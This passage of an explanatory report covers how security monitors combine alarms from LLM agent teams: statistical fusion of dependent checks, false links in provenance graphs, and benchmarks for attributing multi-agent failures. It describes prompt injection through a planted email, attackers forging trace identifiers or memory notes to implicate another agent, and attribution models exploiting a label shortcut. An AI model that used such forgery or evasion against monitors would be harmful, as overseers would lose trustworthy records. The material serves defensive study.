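independent ones, where ρ runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical errors. Bara estimated a value of 0.719 for the errors that the model made when it read one document repeatedly. By the formula, five readings reduce that reading error only as much as 1.3 independent readings would, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.4. Allowing for this dependence made the stated ranges reliable again in Bara's test.

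The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no alarms. In the earlier example with copying in half of the runs, ρ is 0.5, so five alarms count as 1.67. Raising the likelihood ratio to that power gives 14^1.67, or about 81, which implies a 7.5% probability of an attack. The correct figure is 1.7%. The formula uses only the dependence between pairs of checks, which does not determine how often all five fire together.

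An operator could instead tell a language model to count each source once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested that instruction on puzzles whose right answer can be calculated. In each puzzle, two sources each sent three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the errors within a source depended on one another and told the models how strong that dependence was.

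When the three reports had a common source but erred independently, each still deserved full weight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles of this kind, and their stated probabilities went from almost exactly right to typically about 21 percentage points off. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of the 744 puzzles but improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies.

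So a company has to judge the instruction by comparing the model's answers with and without it on cases where the company knows the truth, not by checking whether the model follows it. The puzzles were also easier than an investigation, because the models were told how reliable and how dependent the reports were.

### Rules that hold under any dependence

If nobody knows how the alarms depend on one another, the simplest safe choice is to take the strongest alarm, the one with the lowest p-value, and multiply that p-value by the number of checks. This is known as the Bonferroni correction, and it makes up for having had several chances to find a low p-value. If the lowest of five p-values is 0.004, the corrected value is 0.02. To keep the false-positive rate of the whole chain at or below 5%, each of the five checks may flag at most 1% of harmless runs. Independent checks would then flag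 4.9% of harmless runs between them, but checks that always agree would flag only 1%, so the chain would be stricter than necessary and miss more attacks.

E-values make better use of several moderate alarms. The likelihood ratio of one of the five checks is an e-value because it averages exactly 1 on harmless runs, where it is 14 with a probability of 5% and 0.30 / 0.95 otherwise. Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that the average of several e-values is an e-value however they depend on one another, because averaging cannot raise the mean above 1. The product of several e-values is guaranteed to be an e-value only under further conditions, such as independence.

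A harmless run reaches an e-value of c or more with a probability of at most 1/c. Five alarms with e-values of 14 each multiply to 537,824, which would be overwhelming evidence if the checks were independent, but their average is only 14. Averaging protects against double counting by giving the five alarms no more weight than one, even if they are independent. Vovk and Wang also prove that no other rule that treats all the checks alike and stays valid however they depend on each other can give a higher result, except where that result would be too low to count as evidence. A company that knows some of the alarms' origins can do better by averaging the e-values within each origin and multiplying across origins, provided the origins are independent.

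Covariance intersection deals with numerical estimates instead of alarms. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits the method to Julier and Uhlmann. Engineers developed such methods for sensor networks. In *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) explain that data can travel around these networks and return to its sender as apparent confirmation.

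Suppose one agent estimates that an attacker copied 400 staff records and another estimates 500, each with a variance of 2,500 (a typical error of 50). If the estimates were independent, combining them would give 450 with a variance of 1,250. Covariance intersection combines them using the formula in the table, where w is a chosen weight between 0 and 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the two variances. With equal weights, it also gives 450, but the variance stays at 2,500. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with two estimates of variance 1, which the method combines with no gain in precision.

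The combined variance is never too small as long as the original variances weren't, however the data depend on each other. The result is pessimistic because, as *State Estimation* (2026) puts it, the method treats the data as totally dependent. Funk and colleagues get tighter results by using what is known about which parts of the data are independent. With agents, a language model's stated uncertainty may also be wrong, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

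### Learning which alarms occur together

With enough labelled runs, a company can measure the dependence directly. Suppose that, among runs the first check has flagged, the second check fires in 90% of attacks and 80% of harmless runs. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, instead of 14. Together, the two alarms have a ratio of 14 × 1.125, or 15.75, so the second alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1.4% to just under 1.6%. Multiplying is correct here even though the checks are dependent, because the second ratio is calculated only from runs that the first check flagged.

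The fraud-style detector described earlier does something similar, but its test covered only single agents, so it does not show how well the approach would handle five checks on a chain.

The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Five yes-or-no checks can produce 32 patterns, and the most important one, five alarms on a harmless run, may be very rare. If it never occurs in 1,000 harmless runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Even if all five checks fire in 17% of attacks, the data would then show only that the likelihood ratio is at least about 56 and the probability of an attack at least 5%. To support the 99.8% figure directly, a company would need millions of labelled harmless runs, whereas the tests described so far contain at most a few thousand. The company would also have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the agents or the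 checks, since moving two checks to the same model could make their errors coincide without changing either check's own error rate.

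## How do unrelated events come to look like one attack?

Adding up alarms makes sense only if they come from the same series of events. An analyst who wrongly links the personnel department's genuine staff survey to the phishing email that arrived the same morning may switch off a data agent that was doing its job.

No published study appears to measure how often security tools wrongly join alarms from LLM agents that work together. The A2FV test counted false links and found that sessions from harmless teams tended to cluster, but its synthetic agents never exchanged anything. Most of the evidence comes from research on intrusions into ordinary computer networks.

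### Alarms that happen at the same time

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which raises 20 unrelated alarms a day at random times. Its software joins any two alarms from different agents that occur within ten minutes of each other. There are 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950, pairs of agents, and each pair of agents has 20 × 20, or 400, pairs of alarms. Two random times in a day fall within ten minutes of each other with a probability of just under 20/1,440, or about 1.38%. The expected number of links is therefore:

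4,950 × 400 × 0.0138 ≈ 27,000 a day

All of these links are false. If the software also merges links that share an alarm, it reports the whole day as a single attack involving every agent, because the 2,000 alarms arrive 43 seconds apart on average and a ten-minute gap almost never occurs.

If only 150 of the 4,950 pairs of agents exchange messages, and the software joins alarms only within those pairs, the expected number of links falls to 150 × 400 × 0.0138, or about 830 a day. This removes 97% of the false links because most pairs of agents had no known way of influencing each other. The software can remove most of the rest by also requiring that the agent with the first alarm sent the other a message between the two alarms. If each agent in a pair sends the other ten messages a day at random times, about 28 links a day remain.

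Real alarms are less evenly spread. If they all fall within the same eight working hours, the 27,000 links become about 82,000 and the 830 become about 2,500. Agents are also likely to raise alarms when they are busy, which is when they send most of their messages, so 28 is probably too low.

Restricting links to known handoffs also hides some real attacks. It misses attacks that reach several agents separately and any influence that travels through an unrecorded channel, and the ten-minute limit misses an instruction that stays in shared memory overnight. If an agent passes on an instruction without raising an alarm, the alarms before and after it are not linked. Allowing links across one silent agent would help, but if every agent has three partners, this could triple the number of eligible pairs to 450 and false links to about 2,500.

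### A tool, an account or a routine in common

A shared tool is stronger evidence that two alarms are related when few agents use it. In SC Media's *Why context rules in the AI era*, David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues for connecting events across workflows, for instance when the same MCP server appears in several denied workflows. If 90 of 100 agents use that server, two agents chosen at random will both use it 81% of the time. If only five use it, this will happen 0.2% of the time, so the match deserves attention. It could still be innocent, because a faulty update to the server might set off alarms in all five agents.

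When agents share an account, one agent's actions can be mistaken for another's. If the data agent and a payroll agent both log in to the database as "svc-data", the monthly payroll export may look like the next step after a suspicious request to the data agent.

Some routine work also resembles an attack. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) compares ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, with a program that makes ZIP archives. Both read and write many files quickly, so a detector that watches only one process can easily confuse them. Earlier events may distinguish them, since ransomware might have arrived as an email attachment. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an attacker working through an agent may behave much like the company's own agent pushing against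 its guardrails, so he recommends looking at what happened before and after.

Security analysts call an alarm a "benign trigger" when it is technically correct but has a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that the practitioners they interviewed attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

### An injection that the agent read but did not obey

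Suppose the planning agent reads the hidden instruction in the email, a guardrail flags it, and the agent ignores it. Twenty minutes later, the personnel department asks the same agent to send the staff survey, so the agent requests a query for every staff address. The attempted attack and the query are both real, but the email did not cause the query. The provenance graph may still contain a path from the email to the query, because the same agent read the email and requested the query.

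*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) tests ways of searching the past runs of single agents. It cautions that an observed connection of this kind is not a causal dependency. AScope's 22.7% false-positive rate on AgentDojo comes from runs in which an attack on the agent failed.

On ordinary networks, failed attacks far outnumber successful ones. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while at least 27% concerned failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers.

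These percentages come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they don't carry over to agents. But an agent that reads public web pages or incoming mail is similarly exposed, because anyone can send it an instruction. A company that treats every injection as the start of an attack will always have a suspicious event to connect to whatever the agent does next.

### How one long-running process connects everything

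Tools that investigate intrusions often use a simple rule to connect events. As *SPARSE* (2024) defines it, an event from u₁ to v₁ at time t₁ and an event from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂ are connected if:

v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂

When events are linked by their order in time, anything a process has received counts as a possible cause of anything it does next. A browser or mail program that runs all day soon links many unrelated events. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and *ProGQL* (2025) attributes it to the reliance on time order.

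Lee, Zhang and Xu give an example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user keeps a browser and a mail program open for 29 minutes, visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails. One email contains a link to a malicious program, which the user downloads and runs. When the administrator traces the program back, the log links the browser to 225 network connections, any of which could be the source. Choosing the one closest in time gives the wrong answer, because that connection was to Google.

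The BEEP system divides a long-running program into units that each handle one input, such as an email or web request, and records when one unit passes data to another. The table compares the resulting graphs.

| Method | Connections in the graph | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard log | 354 | The malicious email is one of many possible sources |
| Cutting the log at each network read | 145 | No path leads back to the malicious email |
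| BEEP | 23 | The path from the email to the program is intact |

The middle row is a warning against crude pruning. That method removed more than half the connections, including the ones the administrator needed.

The same problem is bigger in larger systems. In one data-leak case, SPARSE reduced a graph of about 200,000 connections to about 22. That is within the 10 to 100 that technical managers preferred in a survey cited by *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025).

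Routine activity can also add false connections. *HOLMES* (2018) describes a program that copies old log files and becomes connected to an attacker whose activity appears in one of them. Hassan and colleagues simulated an attack in which the attacker altered a server's command history file. Ordinary users who later opened a terminal automatically read that file, so the graph connected them to the attack. Shared memory could create similar false connections between agents, since an agent that loads a common notes file at the start of each job gains a path from every agent that has written to it.

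The problem may be worse for LLM agents. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, points out that every word in an agent's context could influence every later action. Suppose a planning agent reads 200 documents in a day and sends one request after every two documents. If each request depends on everything read so far, the graph has 2 + 4 + … + 200, or 10,100, connections from documents to requests. If the agent instead starts each job with an empty context and reads two documents for it, the graph has 200 connections.

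Starting each job with an empty context is the closest equivalent to BEEP's units, but it helps only if the agent doesn't need what it learned earlier. Sardianos and colleagues would instead keep the context and mark the source of each part. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another approach, in which software estimates which messages influenced a response and then has the model write the response again using only those messages. The other messages cannot directly influence the new response, even if the estimate was wrong about the old one.

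### Evidence planted to implicate another agent

The false links described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also create them on purpose. For example, an attacker who controls the mail agent could copy the data agent's trace identifier into a forged request, or leave a note in shared memory that appears to come from the data agent. Software that joins records by identifier or author would then attribute the request or note to the data agent.

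In a network attack simulated by Valdes and Skinner in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, the attacker floods a target with traffic that carries a forged source address. The final report lists that address among the attacker's assets. Listing it helps describe the attack, but a company that automatically blocks everything on the list could cut off a bystander who really uses the address.

Attackers can also set off false alarms to waste investigators' time. In another of Hassan and colleagues' simulations, an employee steals unreleased designs and uses a script to start harmless processes that look suspicious. Only one of the four resulting alerts concerns the theft. The researchers estimate that checking the three false alerts would take about 1.6 hours, by which time the designs could be online.

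Sardianos and colleagues assume that an attacker may control part of the logging system and invent entries. Their design, HANSARD, would record model calls, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegated tasks at points outside the agents' control, and number the entries in each channel so that a missing one leaves a gap. Numbering does not expose a well-forged entry, so the design also looks for contradictions with another organisation's records, and it requires corroboration from such records before a finding names a responsible party. It stores an agent's explanation of its own behaviour but does not treat it as evidence of a cause, so a manipulated agent cannot shift the blame just by accusing another.

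### What intrusion research has measured

Valdes and Skinner published an influential way of joining alerts in 2001. Their software compares each new alert X with existing groups of alerts Y on features such as the source, target, type of attack and time:

similarity(X, Y) = Σ Eⱼ × similarity(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) / Σ Eⱼ

Each feature j gets a similarity from 0 to 1, and Eⱼ is how strongly the analyst would expect that feature to match if the alerts were related. For example, a forged source address gets a low Eⱼ because a mismatch there is only weak evidence that the alerts are unrelated.

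Suppose two agents' alarms match perfectly in tool, type and time but come from texts with different origins. With equal weights, their similarity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.75, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 would join them. Valdes and Skinner guard against this by setting a minimum similarity for important features. If the similarity for origin must be at least 0.5, the overall similarity of these two alarms becomes zero.

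In three weeks of live use, the software combined 4,439 alerts into 604 groups, a reduction of 86%. The paper's summary gives a reduction of one-half to two-thirds for live use and does not explain the difference. Neither figure shows how many alerts the software joined correctly, since merging all 4,439 into one group would have produced an even larger reduction. One group joined ten small probes spread over six days, which shows why a short time limit can be harmful.

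Hassan and colleagues instead ranked alerts by how rare their history was. Their system, NoDoze, builds a graph of what led to each alert and what followed it, scores each event by how often it had occurred in the company, and combines the scores along the graph's paths. In one simulated case, a malicious program and a technician's diagnostic tool reached the same computer through the same browser, and both set off an alert by connecting to another machine. NoDoze could rank the two alerts differently because the malicious program's history was rare, while the diagnostic tool ran commands that technicians used regularly.

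Researchers tested NoDoze on 191 computers at a company over five days. The company's existing detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from attacks they had simulated and 314 were false. With the threshold set to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones, leaving about 50. The share of alerts that were real rose from 14% to about half.

This is much better evidence about false links than a count of merged alerts, because the researchers knew which alerts were real. But precision would be lower in daily use, because they set the threshold using the same 364 alerts, and 50 attacks in five days is far more than most companies face. The reduced graphs kept all the steps that started or controlled other steps in nine of ten complex attacks, but lost 12% of them in the tenth. Some graphs also included unrelated network connections because those connections were rare.

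The measured error rates do not apply to agents, but requiring a minimum match and splitting a long-running process by job should still work, since neither depends on the type of software. Ranking by rarity is less certain to work, because it suits a network where programs repeat the same actions, and a planning agent may choose a new sequence of tools for an ordinary request. In the phishing example, the query and the mailing could both be routine, so the attack might look more familiar than a legitimate but unusual job.

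### The cost of a false link

A false link can lead a company to isolate an agent that did nothing wrong. In the coincidence example with 830 links a day, each of the 100 agents would appear in about 17 false links. A rule that automatically isolated both agents in every link would stop nearly all 100 agents every day, and would also stop the work of any agent that depended on them.

If the company leaves the decision to analysts instead, they may run out of time. Hassan and colleagues cite estimates that investigating one alert takes 10 to 40 minutes. Even at 10 minutes each, 830 links would take 138 hours a day. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that analysts already spend more than half their time reviewing false alerts.

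People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss the real ones. The retailer Target's security software raised many alerts before thieves stole 40 million card records from the company in 2013. Hassan and colleagues write that the staff took them for false positives because similar alerts were common.

But keeping alarms separate also has a drawback. In one attack that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied, a compromised server set off 1,069 alerts with one series of login attempts, and nobody would want to investigate each alert separately. Having fewer alerts also wouldn't necessarily mean that a company had seen every attack, since the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks from the same period.

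Companies can reduce the damage from a false alarm by choosing a milder response. Brian Golumbeck of the technology company Optiv told IT Brew that an agent acting outside its permitted scope should be killed or have its action referred for a decision. HANSARD takes the second course when its live warnings cross a threshold. It either holds the action until a person approves it or quarantines a memory entry. Holding one mass mailing for ten minutes is much less disruptive than switching off the mail agent, so weaker evidence can justify it.

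### How to check a link before acting on it

A recorded path between two events is a good minimum requirement for linking them, but it doesn't prove that they belong to one attack. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads web pages and writes a report. A rule that flags every path from a web page to a report would catch a malicious page but also flag ordinary research. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, first checks whether the report contains the page's content, even if reworded. If it finds no such evidence, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action with the page's text removed or changed.

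NeuroTaint's test results are probably the nearest available measurement of false links inside agent systems, although they concern links between an untrusted source and a later action rather than between alarms from different agents. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1%, so about 8% of the connections it reported were wrong. Its recall was 93.5%, and its F1 was 0.93, against 0.52 for a method that relies on labels and known paths. However, the researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint was designed to find.

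A similar test could settle the survey case. The company would rerun the planning agent's work from that morning 100 times with the suspicious email and 100 times with a harmless one in its place. If the staff query occurs in 99 runs with the suspicious email and 98 without it, the email probably had little effect.

When a replay is impractical, records of harmless activity can serve as a baseline. If agents routinely look up all staff addresses and then send a mass mailing twice a month, seeing that sequence once more is weak evidence of an attack. The baseline has to come from the company's own agents, and an attacker shouldn't be able to change it by repeating an action. NoDoze limits this risk by counting each kind of event at most once per computer per day.

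An analyst's report should also include the rival explanations that the records have not ruled out. For the survey, these could be:

| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| The email caused the mailing | The email's wording or links in the outgoing messages, and no request from an employee |
| The personnel department ordered the mailing | A request from a verified employee, and perhaps similar surveys in earlier years |
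| Someone planted the connection | A message in one agent's log that is missing from the supposed sender's log |

The analyst can also use the table to see which record to check next. If the only evidence linking the email and the mailing is that they happened on the same morning, the analyst should not report them as one attack.

To check the linking software, a company can run it on shuffled data, pairing one agent's alarms from this Tuesday with another agent's alarms from a different Tuesday. This preserves each agent's daily rhythm but removes any direct influence between them, so any links the software finds are coincidences. In the earlier example, shuffled days would give about 830 links, typically varying by about 29. A real day with 850 links would be unremarkable, while one with 1,000 would suggest that some of the alarms are connected.

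Even that excess would not prove an attack or show which of the 1,000 links were real. Honest agents also influence one another, and a badly formatted file passed from one to the next could set off a false alarm in both. A company therefore needs to run the same comparison on periods it believes were free of attacks, to learn how large the excess normally is.

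## Which agent, and which step, caused a failure?

A chain of events does not show which agent needs repair, even if every link in it is real. One agent may make a mistake, a second may repeat it, and a third may fail to catch it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the responsible agent and step. Since 2025, they have built several benchmarks to measure how well language models do it.

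These benchmarks contain ordinary errors, such as an invented fact, a badly divided task or a malformed web search, rather than attacks. An attacker may try to make the responsible step look normal, so a method's accuracy on these errors doesn't reliably predict how well it would trace the phishing messages back to the email.

### Two rules for choosing the step to blame

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, counts a step in a failed run as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct step, and letting the agents continue from there, would make the run succeed. Several steps can meet this test, so the benchmark attributes the failure to the earliest one and the agent that took it.

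Chen, Wang and colleagues use a different rule for TraceElephant, the benchmark they published in April 2026 (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*). They blame the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run can still recover, so they blame the step where that agent misses it.

Suppose a research agent reads a contract at step 2 and writes down the wrong end date. Steps 3 and 4 produce a renewal plan based on that date. At step 5, a reviewer whose job is to compare the plan with the contract approves the plan, and the system submits it.

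| | Step 2, research agent | Step 5, reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Would correcting this step alone have saved the run? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the run still succeed after this step? | Yes, if the reviewer caught the error | No |
| Who&When rule | Blamed | Not blamed |
| TraceElephant rule | Not blamed | Blamed |

A developer could reasonably prefer either rule. Repairing the research agent would prevent this mistake, while a better reviewer would also catch other agents' mistakes. But the same answer can be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

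Both rules treat the outcome as certain, although an LLM may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, work with probabilities instead:

V(t) = the chance of success if the run continues from the end of step t

loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose the contract system succeeds 90% of the time when it has the right date, and a wrong date ruins the plan unless the reviewer catches it. The table shows the chance of success for a good reviewer and a poor one.

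| Wrong dates the reviewer catches | Before step 2 | After step 2 | After step 5 | Share of the loss at step 2 | Share of the loss at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The Who&When rule identifies step 2 as the cause in both cases. The TraceElephant rule identifies step 5 in both, because even a reviewer that catches one error in ten could still have prevented the failure. Shen and colleagues choose the step with the largest loss, which is the reviewer's step if the reviewer is good and the research agent's step if the reviewer is poor.

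The TraceElephant rule, taken literally, might never apply to an LLM, because a lucky recovery is nearly always possible. Shen and colleagues use a statistical version called the point of no return, which is the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point they test.

### Who&When and its labels

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A single program, CaptainAgent, automatically assembled all but one of the systems, which limits their variety. Those teams produced 126 of the runs, and Magentic-One, the Microsoft system from the SentinelAgent case study, produced the other 58. The tasks are general questions that usually require the agents to look up and combine information.

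Three annotators chose the agent and step to blame in each run. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. They did not make the repairs and rerun the systems, so the labels are expert judgements about what a repair would have done.

The original study tested three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- **Whole log:** The model reads the complete log and names the agent and step.
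- **Step by step:** The model reads the log in order, decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step is left. A log of 64 steps needs six decisions, and one wrong decision loses the error for good.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked best for finding the step.

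Even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because some runs are short enough for random guessing to do well. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods with random guessing. Guessing finds the right step in 19.1% of the CaptainAgent runs, while the methods find it in 15.9% to 17.8%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, the methods find the right step in 5.2% to 6.9% of cases, and guessing finds it in 4.2%.

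### Three results from 2026

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent teams, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent whose planning and tool modules count as separate components. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the full traces and let it look up the input and output of any step. The model named the right agent in 65.9% of the failures and the right step in 30.3%.

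For those scores, the model also received the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Without that information, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%. Investigators often don't have it, especially if the agents were working on a question nobody had answered before.

In Magentic-One, early mistakes were much harder to find than late ones. Accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure was 8% for errors in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor plan may show no effect until much later, whereas a late mistake often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

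*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, August 2026) uses a small, specially trained model instead of questioning a large one. It represents the meaning of each step as numbers, then adds information from the steps before and after it. It keeps these two kinds of information separate because earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, while later steps show its consequences. ASCon then combines each agent's steps into a profile of that agent, uses the profile to reassess the steps, and gives every agent and step a probability of being at fault.

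ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of 790 test runs and the right step in 63.3%. These runs and the 3,208 training runs came from the same dataset, TracerTraj. When Jiang and colleagues applied ASCon to Who&When without further training, its accuracy fell to 45.7% for the agent and 20.1% for the step.

One possible reason is how researchers made the data. *AgenTracer* describes labelling the TracerTraj runs by replaying failures with changes and by injecting faults. Injection gives a reliable label because the researchers know which step they spoiled, but it may leave marks that a real error would not.

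*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such marks in another benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators replayed part of a successful run exactly, injected an error, and kept the run only if the error made it fail. In the runs of one text-game agent, the injection had left no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

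Models trained on those labels learned the shortcut. They beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but adding task-related reasoning after the faulty step lowered their accuracy by up to 99 points, compared with at most nine for models without this training. The audit did not cover TracerTraj, so it is not an explanation for ASCon's fall, but its results are a good reason to distrust high scores on data that resembles the training data.

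ASCon was more useful as an input to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3% of the decisive steps in Who&When by itself and 43.5% when it also received ASCon's probabilities. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent rose from 58.7% to 67.4%. The combination can do better than either model alone if ASCon often ranks the right step second or third and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then selects it.

Liao and colleagues take a third approach in their October paper, which traces how an error spreads. Their method, EMFA, uses a language model in five stages:

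1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which others.
3. It traces that information back from the visible failure and marks where an error entered, passed on, changed or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
4. It picks up to two suspects from the error paths and up to two from the loops.
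5. It judges which suspect's repair would have saved the run.

With GPT-4o, EMFA found the right agent in 74.1% of the Magentic-One runs and the right step in 32.8%. For the CaptainAgent runs, the figures were 66.7% and 50.0%. Both parts of the search improved accuracy. For example, without the suspects from loops, step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

EMFA's lead over the previous best method is small in absolute terms. It correctly identifies the step that caused the failure in two more of the 58 Magentic-One runs and five or six more of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. When several repairs seem sufficient, EMFA also relies on fixed principles to choose between suspects, such as the agent that wrote a faulty plan and the one that carried it out. These principles are partly conventions about blame, and other annotators might follow different ones.

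### Are the scores comparable?

The table puts the main results together. The percentages for EMFA combine its two groups of runs.

| Source | Benchmark | Failed runs | Model | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, best results | Who&When | 184 | General LLM | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Who&When | 184 | ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Who&When | 184 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon | 67.4% | 43.5% |
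| Liao and colleagues | Who&When | 184 | GPT-4o with EMFA | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | 220 | GPT-4o | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 790 | ASCon alone | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Only the Who&When rows can be compared directly, and even those studies differ in their models and in the information they supplied. The EMFA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro results differ by about three runs for the agent and two for the step, too few to rank them. The scores on TraceElephant and TracerTraj come from different runs and different ways of choosing the right answer, so ASCon's 63.3% does not show that it is twice as good as GPT-4o was on TraceElephant.

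On Who&When, accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure has roughly tripled since 2025. Much of the rise comes from better procedures rather than newer models, because Liao and colleagues still used GPT-4o. Their method did worse with three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, though this may be because its instructions suit GPT-4o better. The table omits the strongest models of autumn 2026, so accuracy on these benchmarks may already be higher.

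A score only measures how well a method matches the labels, and the labels can be disputed. On TraceElephant, the annotators' first independent choices had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, so each run has one official answer, though another may still be defensible. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) cites a newer benchmark, MP-Bench, that accepts several plausible steps for the same failure.

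Language models can also influence the labels. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three models suggested likely failure points before human annotators made the final choice. The suggestions help annotators work through very long logs, but may bias them towards the models' answers.

### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Suppose a user asks about sales in 2024 and a search agent looks up 2023. The outputs alone suggest that the search agent made a mistake. But its input might show that the software had removed the year when shortening the conversation, in which case the developer should fix the software. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be attributed reliably from the outputs alone.

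An experiment on TraceElephant measured the effect of hiding parts of the same traces from GPT-4o. The metadata includes the list of agents, their instructions and tools, and the system's design.

| What the model could see | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy in identifying the decisive step differs by 13 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 76% improvement. The runs, model and labels stayed the same, so this is fairly strong evidence that the inputs affect accuracy. But GPT-4o still missed about 70% of the decisive steps with the full trace, so complete records alone do not solve the problem.

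### Running the repair instead of imagining it

In EMFA's final stage, called counterfactual verification, the language model predicts what a repair would have done without testing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause from something that occurred alongside the failure. They want researchers to restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the agents continue. Few studies do this. Two language-model reviewers classified 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

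Chen and colleagues tried a limited version. GPT-4o proposed up to three suspects. For each one, the software replayed the run up to the suspect's step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. Accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers across the 220 failures. Both rules for assigning blame require knowing whether the whole run would have succeeded, but the replay shows only whether a repair improves the next three steps.

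Letting a model run code may help in a different way. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge model can run tests and inspect error logs to decide whether a failure came from the agent or from a defective task. With GPT-5.2 Codex as the judge, agreement with people was 0.833, close to the 0.929 between human annotators. The benefit of running code varied between models, and distinguishing agent failures from defective tasks is easier than identifying one step in a long log.

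Shen and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its failed runs, let it finish, and checked its work with the task's official tests. Their main experiment covered 47 failed runs and averaged 331 restarts per run. They also asked four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to read each failed run and name the first mistake.

Only seven of the models' 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. The researchers measured that chance before and after 95 different steps that the models had blamed, and for 64 of them it did not fall. With as few as 16 restarts from before a step and 16 from after it, the measured difference can easily be off by 18 points, so some of the 64 may have caused a small loss. The more telling result is that only four of the 95 steps showed a drop of 20 points or more.

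The models may have been right about the mistakes, because an agent can make a real mistake that it would usually correct, which hardly changes the chance of success. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, which may include mistakes that the agent had overcome. A human annotator rarely found fault with the successful runs, but five of the ten steps that the researchers tested from that person's labels also showed no drop in the chance of success.

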